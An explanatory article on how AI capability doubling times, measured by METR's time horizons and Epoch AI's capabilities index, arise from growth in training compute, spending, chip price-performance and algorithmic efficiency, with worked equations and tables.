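# How growth in compute, spending and algorithms produces steady AI capability doubling times

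## Capability trends and doubling times

Several measures of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do have grown by roughly the same factor each year. Forecasters describe this growth by its doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double, because that time stays roughly constant when a quantity grows this way. The best-known example is the length of software tasks that leading AI models can complete, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and faster towards the end of that period. How long such a trend can last depends on its causes: the computing power used in training, the efficiency of developers' methods, and the money that pays for both.

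### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time. On an ordinary chart, this growth makes a curve that keeps getting steeper. On a logarithmic chart, where each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor (1, 10, 100), it makes a straight line. If that line bends upward, the doubling time is getting shorter, and if it flattens, the doubling time is getting longer.

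The slope of the line is the log growth rate, the yearly change in the quantity's natural logarithm. A quantity with log growth rate $g$ multiplies by $e^{g}$ each year and doubles in $\ln 2 / g$ years, where $\ln 2$ is about 0.693. For example, a doubling time of seven months, or 0.583 years, gives $g = 0.693 / 0.583 = 1.19$, so the quantity multiplies by $e^{1.19}$, or about 3.3, each year.

Log rates are useful because they can be added, whereas doubling times can't simply be added or averaged. Suppose a company triples its chip budget every year (a log rate of 1.10) while each dollar buys one and a half times as much computing power as the year before (0.41). The computing power it buys then grows at a log rate of about 1.5, or 4.5-fold a year, and doubles every 5.5 months. If computing power per dollar stopped growing, the rate would fall to 1.10 and the doubling time would lengthen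 to 7.6 months.

### How METR builds the time horizon

The best-known trend is in time horizon, a measure that the research non-profit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%.

The construction starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a program can score automatically. METR pays professionals to attempt them against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each AI model on every task, six times over according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and fits a curve for the way the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026),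 in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the human time, $\alpha$ reflects the model's ability and $\beta$ sets how quickly success drops off. The 50% horizon is the $t$ at which $p$ equals one half, which works out to $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. For GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, it is about four minutes. Release dates play no part in the fit. They come in only when someone plots the horizons against time, so the exponential trend is a finding about the models and not something the method builds in.

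A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would. Its success rate also varies between tasks of similar length. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task lengths are based on the time needed by someone new to the project, like a freelancer, rather than an employee who knows the code.

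### How the Epoch Capabilities Index puts benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and any single one has a narrow useful range. Weak models all score near zero on it and strong models all score near the top. The research group Epoch AI gets around this by stitching many benchmarks together into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistical model:

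$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models scored on different benchmarks can be compared through other models scored on both. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

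The scale has no natural unit, and it has no natural zero because adding a constant to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the zero point at the difficulty of one easy benchmark. The public index shifts and rescales the values so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Doubling an ECI score therefore has no meaning, and progress is measured in points per year.

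So why does a straight line on the ECI count as exponential growth? Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's horizons and found that capability tracks the *logarithm* of the horizon, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Their formula, with the horizon in minutes, is

$$\text{time horizon} = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

It gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5, near METR's own estimates. Because capability sits in the exponent, each fixed addition to capability multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. Ho and colleagues measured frontier progress at 0.55 of their units a year, which makes a log growth rate of $3.69 \times 0.55 = 2.03$ for the horizon, or 7.6-fold a year. (Their text rounds the doubling time to five months, but the formula yields 4.1.)

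The same formula converts differences on the public index, the ECI, into time-horizon doublings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the original scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about 4.5 ECI points. This relationship holds among models released up to 2025 but may not hold for later ones.

### The headline trends

METR's first dataset, from March 2025, gave a doubling time of about seven months over 2019–2025. In early 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, at 196 days (METR still calls this seven months, though it is nearer six and a half). For models since 2023 it was 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161, and for models since 2024 it was 89 days.

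The newest figures are from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information, states that the horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a work week.

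Epoch AI finds that the frontier on the ECI has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Earlier models not trained to reason this way advanced by 6 points a year. The acceleration may be narrower than it appears on the index, since Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found it mainly in programming and mathematics.

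| Trend | Doubling time of the horizon | Log growth rate per year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, first suite, 2019–2025 | 7 months | 1.19 | 3.3× |
| Time horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 1.93 | 6.9× |
| Time horizon 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 2.86 | 17× |
| Time horizon, November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 2.31 | 10× |
| ECI, non-reasoning models (6 points a year) | about 9 months, converted | 0.93 | 2.5× |
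| ECI, reasoning models (14 points a year) | about 3.8 months, converted | 2.17 | 8.8× |

The two measures agree fairly well on the recent pace, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because the conversion for the ECI rows was fitted to METR's horizons. The estimated pace also depends on the choice of tasks. For largely the same models, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old task suite and 131 days on the new one. Scores for GPT-4 fell by as much as 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

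### Where the measures run out

Time Horizon 1.1 includes tasks that take from under two minutes to more than eight hours. Only 31 of them take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those; the other lengths are estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the suite as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models failed too few tasks to show the task length at which their success rate drops to half. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the 131-day doubling time. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

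The November suite adds much longer tasks and some that require judgment, and the models did worse on these. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. If every human time were too long by the same factor, correcting the error would lower the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertain human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR may also have had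 stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a bias that he could not test and that could change the slope.

The difficulty of a task for AI also doesn't rise evenly with the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI directly from the results and found that it was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. As models passed through the flat range, some of the rise in their measured horizons required little improvement in ability.

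The ECI has a longer range because Epoch can keep adding harder benchmarks, but its top end is uncertain. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how difficult those are. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

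Naam (2026) emphasizes this gap most, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that, at 80% success, horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 times those that OpenAI found on its internal research work, and 41 times Google's. If that ratio were constant, it would matter a lot for how useful the models are today but would not affect the doubling time. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmarks imply. A widening gap would affect the trend, but four months is only about one doubling, a short record compared with several years.

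Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree means the same rise in temperature. This seems right, and it means that a doubling time can describe the time horizon on a given set of tasks, but not capability in general.

### From the line to its causes

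Both measures are calculated only from which tasks or questions a model got right, and use no data on chips, budgets or research. A straight line therefore describes only outputs, and extending it assumes that whatever raised them will continue at the same pace. Starting from a horizon of 40 hours, or one work week, two more years of doubling every 3.6 months would bring it to about 4,000 hours, or two working years. At the older seven-month pace, it would reach about 430 hours.

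Past data can't show whether growth will stay exponential or slow down. METR found that an exponential fitted its 2019–2025 time horizons much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. But an S-curve, which eventually levels off at a ceiling, looks just like an exponential early on, when small changes in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling. Evidence of a coming slowdown therefore has to come from trends in compute, spending and algorithms.

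Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the input that researchers can count most directly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that it has grown fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. This is a log rate of 1.61 and a doubling time of 5.2 months. The time horizon grew more slowly than training compute over 2019–2025 but has grown faster than it since 2023, so the two do not rise in fixed proportion. Companies also use experimental compute for research runs other than the final training of a released model.

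Algorithms are the methods developers use to turn compute into a capable model, including network design, the choice of data and the training procedure. Algorithmic efficiency measures progress in these methods by the compute needed to reach a given capability. After a threefold gain, a developer can reach the same capability with a third of the operations. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, measured relative to a reference year. If compute grew fivefold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute would grow fifteenfold.

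Spending pays for chips and for the people who improve the algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training has been rising 3.5-fold a year, and that the computing power a dollar of AI chips buys has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, which is close to the observed growth, although the figures cover different periods. By these estimates, most of the growth in compute has come from larger budgets. A budget that rises 3.5-fold a year is 43 times as large after three years. No economy grows nearly that fast, so AI's share of total output must rise for as long as spending grows at this rate.

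## How growth in inputs becomes a doubling time

Training compute, algorithmic efficiency and the time horizon all tend to grow exponentially, so one equation can link their growth rates. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive this equation by assuming that the horizon depends only on effective compute.

### Deriving the growth equation

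Call the time horizon $Y$, training compute $C$ and algorithmic efficiency $A$. Effective compute is $A \times C$, and the assumption is that

$$Y = F(A \times C)$$

where $F$ is any smooth function that turns effective compute into a horizon. Multiplying $A$ by $C$ treats better methods and more compute as interchangeable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* pictures this as a line of capability against training compute, which better methods move to the left by the same distance at every point.

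The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so $\ln(AC) = \ln A + \ln C$. Differentiating with respect to time turns each logarithm into a log growth rate, so effective compute $AC$ grows at $g_A + g_C$.

What remains is to convert growth in effective compute into growth in the horizon. The conversion factor is the capability return $r$, the percentage rise in the horizon for each 1% rise in effective compute. By the chain rule,

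$$g_Y = r\,(g_C + g_A) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{doubling time} = \frac{\ln 2}{r\,(g_C + g_A)}$$

Here $g_C$ is how fast developers scale up their training runs, and $g_A$ is how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. The horizon doubles each time effective compute doubles if $r$ is 1, and each time it quadruples if $r$ is 0.5. Any change in the growth of spending or of computing power per dollar affects the doubling time through $g_C$.

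For a worked example, take Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows fivefold a year, which makes $g_C$ 1.61. Whitfill and colleagues put algorithmic progress at 1.265, or about 3.5-fold a year. They also estimate a capability return of 0.454, from two families of models that each used the same methods at several sizes. Then

$$g_Y = 0.454 \times (1.61 + 1.265) = 1.305$$

and the doubling time is $0.693 / 1.305 = 0.531$ years, or 6.4 months. Effective compute grows almost 18-fold a year in this example, but the horizon grows only 3.7-fold, because the return is well below 1.

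This is close to the seven months that METR measured for 2019–2025. But the match doesn't test the equation, because Whitfill and colleagues derived the 3.5-fold figure from METR's horizons.

### What keeps a doubling time constant

The doubling time is constant when $r\,(g_C + g_A)$ is constant, which is simplest when all three terms are constant. Constant growth rates in compute and algorithms mean that both grow exponentially, and a constant return $r$ means that $F$ is a power law, $Y = k\,(AC)^r$, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

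The doubling time depends on the percentage growth of inputs, not their size. Suppose a developer trains on 1 unit of compute and adds 4 units every year. Compute grows fivefold in the first year (from 1 to 5), 1.8-fold in the second (5 to 9) and 1.4-fold in the third (9 to 13). Because compute's growth rate keeps falling, the doubling time lengthens.

Why would the return be constant? *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a simple mechanism. Suppose a task of length $n$ consists of $n$ independent steps, and a model fails each step with probability $\epsilon$. It completes the task with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$, so its 50% horizon is

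$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-\epsilon)} \approx \frac{0.693}{\epsilon}$$

Halving a model's error rate doubles its horizon. A model that fails 1% of steps has a horizon of 69 steps, and one that fails 0.5% has a horizon of 138. Error rates typically fall as a power law in compute, so each doubling of compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

Real tasks fit this picture only loosely. If failures were independent, a model would succeed on about half its attempts at any task whose length equals its horizon. In METR's tests, however, for most of these tasks, GPT-5 succeeded on either every attempt or none. Some tasks evidently need an ability that the model either has or lacks, and the mechanism does not explain how quickly models gain such abilities.

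Whitfill and colleagues also argue for a constant return in another way. If the horizon and effective compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, then $r$, the ratio of those rates, was constant too. The algebra is right, but the argument assumes steady algorithmic progress, for which there is little evidence. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted data on 231 models and assumed a constant rate of progress in their main equation. They then tested whether the rate had changed once, at the start of any year from 2016 to 2020. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017, but for other years the difference was usually marginal, and they note that their test was too weak to rule out smaller changes.

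A doubling time can also stay constant because faster growth in one input offsets slower growth in another. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) describes something like this. It starts with Epoch AI's trends of 4.5-fold a year for compute and threefold for algorithms, then estimates that compute growth will slow to about 3.5-fold while algorithmic progress has risen to about 4.5-fold. Effective compute would grow 13.5-fold a year at the old rates and about 16-fold at the new ones. With a return of 0.454, the doubling times would be 7.0 and 6.6 months, a difference too small to see on a chart of time horizons. Redwood Research notes that METR's trend looked surprisingly smooth while the source of the gains was probably shifting.

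Changing one or two terms of the worked example shows what shortens a doubling time and what lengthens it:

| Change to the worked example | Log growth rate of horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.30 | 6.4 months |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year, not 5-fold | 0.99 | 8.4 months |
| Compute stops growing | 0.57 | 14.5 months |
| Algorithms improve 10-fold a year, not 3.5-fold | 1.78 | 4.7 months |
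| Return falls from 0.454 to 0.3 | 0.86 | 9.6 months |
| Return rises from 0.454 to 0.6 | 1.72 | 4.8 months |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold, algorithms improve 7-fold | 1.30 | 6.4 months |

A one-time jump in an input lengthens the horizon but, unlike a faster growth rate, doesn't shorten its doubling time. If a new method made training ten times as efficient overnight, the horizon would become 2.8 times as long and then keep growing at the old pace. Someone with only a year or two of data could easily mistake the jump for a permanently shorter doubling time.

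The equation can also be solved for algorithmic progress or the return, given an observed trend. METR's trend since 2023 has a log growth rate of 1.93 a year. With compute growing fivefold a year and a return of 0.454, algorithms would have to improve about 14-fold a year to produce that trend. If algorithms improved only 3.5-fold a year, the return would have to be 0.67. METR's horizons fit both explanations equally well.

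### Two worlds with the same trend line

If the return is 0.454 and chip prices never change, growth in compute alone or better algorithms alone could double the horizon every 6.4 months. Developers could train on almost 18 times as much compute each year without improving their methods, or they could keep training runs the same size and improve their methods enough to raise efficiency almost 18-fold a year. A forecaster who saw only the horizons would project the same trend in both cases.

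Now freeze spending in both worlds. In the compute world, growth stops at once, because a fixed budget buys the same compute every year. In the algorithm world, developers were not raising their training budgets anyway, so the horizon carries on doubling and is 50 times as long after three years. (With real chips the compute world would do slightly better. If computing power per dollar kept growing 1.49-fold a year, the horizon would double about every 46 months.)

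If capability growth came from algorithms alone, it would continue at the same pace through a spending freeze only if a fixed research budget kept producing improvements at the same rate. People disagreed about this in the comments on *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a forum post about a study of image-recognition software. One commenter argued that a ban on larger training runs would do little to slow algorithmic progress, because researchers find better methods through many small runs. Another replied that compute *causes* algorithmic progress, since researchers must try many ideas to find the few that work, and that estimates of this kind "are not causal models of research".

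Some evidence favours the first commenter. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett catalogued 36 innovations behind LLaMA 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each one. He concluded that caps on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But he also found that the requirements doubled every year for innovations that used significant resources. A cap that allows today's experiments could therefore become more restrictive over time, and a freeze on all research spending would be harsher than a cap on the size of runs.

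Algorithmic progress can depend on compute in another way if a method saves more at larger scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models using the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A developer who switched to transformers and kept scaling up would record rising efficiency every year without inventing anything new.

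This can be added to the growth equation. Let efficiency rise by $\eta$ percent for each 1% rise in compute, and let $a$ be the progress that comes from new methods at a fixed scale. Then $g_A = a + \eta\, g_C$, and

$$g_Y = r\,\big[(1+\eta)\,g_C + a\big]$$

While compute grows steadily, this equation is indistinguishable from the original. The two differ when compute stops growing, because only $a$ remains. In the worked example, freezing compute lengthens the doubling time to 14.5 months if algorithmic progress is fully independent of scale, and to 29 months if half of it depends on scale. The scale-dependent share may be more than half. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct (measured in logarithms) to two changes that help more at larger scale, although they had to extrapolate from models far smaller than the ones developers release.

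### Why past data fit both worlds

Suppose the return is constant and algorithms improve at a steady rate. The horizon in year $t$ is then

$$\ln Y = \text{constant} + r \ln C + r\,g_A\,t$$

If compute has also grown exponentially, $\ln C$ is itself a straight line in $t$, and the equation reduces to

$$\ln Y = \text{constant} + r\,(g_C + g_A)\,t$$

A chart gives only the slope. Compute growth is known, but $r$ and $g_A$ are not, and infinitely many pairs of them produce the same slope. Statisticians call this problem collinearity. When two causes rise together, we can't tell from the data how much each contributed. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues list it as a limitation of their study because developers have historically introduced better algorithms and larger training runs at the same time.

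Researchers can separate the effects of compute and algorithms only because developers use different amounts of compute in the same year. They compare models of the same age and different sizes to estimate the effect of compute, then attribute the rest of the improvement over time to algorithms. But developers don't choose the size of their models at random. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that they can decide how far to scale up after seeing how well their methods work in small trials. Researchers will underestimate algorithmic progress if developers with better methods also train on more data, because they will attribute gains from the methods to the data. They will overestimate it if better methods let developers use less data.

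Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. When he set true progress at 45% a year, the standard method estimated 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5 between data and the quality of methods, and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. He also compared Ho and colleagues' estimate of how strongly extra data improves a model with results from controlled experiments. A first-pass comparison suggested that they had overstated the rate of algorithmic progress about ninefold. He warns that the estimate and the experimental results could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. But even an error half that size would change which of the two worlds ours resembles.

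Researchers studying much the same years have reached opposite conclusions. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released from October 2022 to March 2025 and attributed 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. Redwood Research judged that most progress in the two years to May 2025 was algorithmic, and that a new system trained with only GPT-4's compute wouldn't be much worse than o3, a leading OpenAI model of the time.

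Much of the disagreement between Mertens and colleagues and Redwood Research seems to come from which models they compare. Mertens and colleagues' frontier runs from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and they estimate that compute increased nearly 5,000-fold between those models. Growth of fivefold a year would produce at most a 56-fold increase over the whole period of their data. Compute would be expected to explain most of the difference between models that far apart. Redwood Research compares models that are closer in compute, which leaves more for algorithms to explain, but its figure is an informed guess, not a fitted estimate. Neither analysis settles how much each input contributed to the time-horizon trend.

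Each input's effect is easier to identify when the inputs stop growing together. Epoch AI mentions a recent year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if compute alone drives progress. The Epoch writer thinks better training data is the more likely cause.

### Algorithmic progress as a remainder

Nobody can count algorithmic efficiency the way they can count chips. A common solution is to measure everything else and solve the growth equation for what is missing:

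$$g_A = \frac{g_Y}{r} - g_C$$

This is how Whitfill and colleagues got their 3.5-fold a year. Combined with a seven-month doubling time, that figure implies that compute grew about 3.9-fold a year. The worked example gave 6.4 months instead of seven only because it used another source's compute trend of fivefold a year. With 3.9-fold, it would have returned exactly the seven months that went in.

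The circularity is clearer when the return changes. In each row below, compute grows 3.9-fold a year and algorithmic progress is whatever is left over:

| Assumed return | Algorithmic progress left over | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 13.6-fold a year | 7 months |
| 0.454 | 3.5-fold a year | 7 months |
| 0.60 | 1.9-fold a year | 7 months |
| 0.88 | none | 7 months |

The equation fits every row perfectly, even though the rows describe very different situations. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the return or the rate of algorithmic progress is right.

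Whitfill and colleagues measure the return separately, so their row of the table is not arbitrary. They also note that their result is close to the threefold a year that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found by a different method. This is only weak support, because Whitfill and colleagues' 95% interval runs from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year, and a wide range of results would have fallen within it.

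Economists have the same difficulty with productivity. In growth accounting, they subtract the contributions of labour and capital from output growth and treat the remainder, known as the Solow residual, as a measure of technological progress. *Total Factor Productivity*, a history of the idea, describes the residual as "a measure of our ignorance", because it also includes every measurement error.

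The remainder in AI is just as mixed. It includes better network designs, cleaner data, additional training after the main run, and any error in the compute estimates. Tuning models to do well on the tasks in a test also counts as algorithmic progress. But the remainder leaves out some real progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers work hard to keep ever larger groups of chips busy. When they succeed, the share of the chips' capacity in use stays level while training runs grow, so their work appears in the figures as growth in compute.

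### From accounting to cause

The growth equation can fit any history of horizons and compute exactly, because for any rising function $F$ there is a series of values for $A$ that makes it true. A forecast also needs a causal claim about how the horizon will respond if compute growth changes. That requires the return to hold at scales nobody has reached yet, and knowing how the change in compute growth would affect algorithmic progress.

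Past trends provide little evidence about what growth in compute or better algorithms would achieve alone. Epoch AI gives the example of scaling up GPT-4 tenfold with the techniques available when OpenAI built it. Nobody did this, so someone would have to run the experiment to find out the result. *Notes on Growth Accounting* similarly treats growth accounting for economies as a preliminary step, most useful when the causes of growth in inputs are largely separate from the causes of technological change. In AI these causes overlap a great deal, because the same companies pay for training runs, experiments and researchers from the same budgets.

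Forecasters have to assume how algorithmic progress relates to spending and compute. In 2023 Epoch AI published a model that multiplied investment, computing power per dollar and algorithmic progress to project effective compute. In that model, algorithms improve at a rate that doesn't depend on spending. Whitfill and colleagues assume instead that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, so slower growth in compute eventually slows algorithmic progress in proportion.

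The doubling time depends heavily on whether algorithmic progress slows when compute growth does. Suppose the log growth rate of compute in the worked example halves, from 1.61 to 0.80. If algorithms keep improving at the old rate, the doubling time lengthens from 6.4 months to 8.9 months. If algorithmic progress also halves, it lengthens to 12.7 months.

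## What makes training compute grow

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, and faster chips explain only part of that growth. Developers have also bought many more chips and run them for longer, and neither increase can continue at the same pace indefinitely.

### How estimates of the growth rate changed

In the first well-known estimate, *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, using data on more models, found growth of only about fourfold a year since 2010. A 2024 update by Epoch AI, with three times as many compute estimates, found nearly the same rate, 4.1-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6.

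Some of the difference comes from AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems that play the board game Go. They used unusually large amounts of compute for their time, mostly to simulate games. OpenAI's data ended with AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI found that including the two systems makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

Even without them, growth in training compute among the ten largest models of the day slowed to about 4.2-fold a year around 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments were small relative to the chips researchers already had, so they could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. Training compute for language models grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2024, but growth for the largest ones also slowed, to about fivefold a year after mid-2020, when they had caught up with the biggest models of other kinds.

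These rates fit the later record well. GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3×10²³ operations to train. Growth of four- to fivefold a year from there gives 1×10²⁵ to 3×10²⁵ by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2×10²⁵. But a forecaster in 2020 wouldn't have known which rate to use. The data available then showed training compute growing 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for the largest, so the forecast could have ranged from 8×10²⁴ to 7×10²⁵.

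The trend is least certain for the most recent models because leading labs now disclose little. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. The fivefold figure could therefore miss a slowdown in the past year and a half.

### Two ways to split the growth

The compute in a training run is the product of four physical quantities:

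$$C = N \times s \times u \times T$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $s$ is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, $u$ is utilisation (the fraction of peak speed the run achieves) and $T$ is the length of the run in seconds. Epoch AI estimated that since 2018 the number of chips has grown 1.69-fold a year, run length 1.53-fold and chip speed 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. By 2025 the largest machines had more than 100,000 AI chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

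These three rates multiply to 3.65-fold a year, while Epoch AI's direct estimate of compute growth over the same period was 4.17-fold. Each rate comes from a different sample because developers disclose different facts about different models. For models where all three quantities are known, their product grew 4.27-fold a year. Epoch AI left utilisation out of the breakdown. It had figures for only 22 models, in which utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year.

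The other way to split compute is by money. If $p$ is the price of using one chip for one second, the run costs $D = N \times T \times p$, and so

$$C = D \times \frac{s\,u}{p}$$

The fraction is the number of operations a dollar buys. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) use a version of this formula to estimate what runs cost. Their standard chip, Nvidia's H800, has a peak speed of 9.89×10¹⁴ operations per second. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, both within the ranges they assume, a dollar buys about 4.5×10¹⁷ operations. At that rate, a run the size of GPT-4's would cost about $45 million.

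Mixing the two splits counts some growth twice. Multiplying the 3.5-fold growth in cost by 1.53 for longer runs would be a mistake, because the cost of a run already reflects its length and the number of chips. Figures in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* show the overlap. The purchase price of the chips in a leading cluster rose 1.9-fold a year, and runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Multiplying these gives 2.7-fold a year, close to the 2.5-fold that *AI in 2030* estimates for the cost of a run, which includes only the part of the chips' lifetime that the run uses.

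Chip speed and price-performance also overlap. Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016 but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so Epoch AI rates it 37 times more cost-effective. Multiplying growth in spending by growth in chip speed would therefore overstate growth in computing power, because it ignores the higher price of each chip.

On Epoch AI's current figures, bigger budgets account for about three-quarters of the growth in training compute, measured on a log scale, and better price-performance accounts for the rest. The two factors multiply to roughly the fivefold total, but the close match may be partly luck. *AI in 2030* gives older estimates of 2.5-fold growth in cost and 1.3-fold growth in price-performance, which multiply to only 3.3-fold, well short of the four- to fivefold growth in compute that Epoch AI measured.

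### What a dollar of chips buys

Epoch AI measures price-performance by adding up the computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter and dividing it by what buyers paid, in 2025 dollars. By this measure, price-performance grew 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then about doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the previous generation. Since the record covers just three years, a different start or end date could change the average a lot. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was 35% a year.

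Epoch AI's measure of chip performance leaves out gains from lower numerical precision. A chip can do more operations per second if each number has fewer bits, but the measure multiplies speed by the number of bits, which cancels the advantage. Training compute counts operations whatever their precision, so switching to fewer bits does raise it. Denain and Wu put the H800's peak speed at 1.53 times as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. For a developer, this is a one-time gain equal to about three months of growth at fivefold a year.

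A change of supplier can bring a similar one-time gain. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, according to Epoch AI's figures. But much of this advantage could come from Nvidia's profit margin, because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturers and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia.

Compute grows more slowly than spending when its price rises. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting an AI chip for an hour had gone up about 30% that year as demand exceeded supply. After a 30% rise, a budget 3.5 times as large pays for only 2.7 times as many hours on the same chips. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for the third quarter of 2026 was $9.86 billion, and Sacra, a research firm that covers technology companies, reports that Anthropic blamed its lower margin mainly on $5 billion of more expensive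 short-term compute. Epoch AI's price-performance series would not show such a rise, because it ends in 2025, uses purchase prices and gives most chips a single price throughout.

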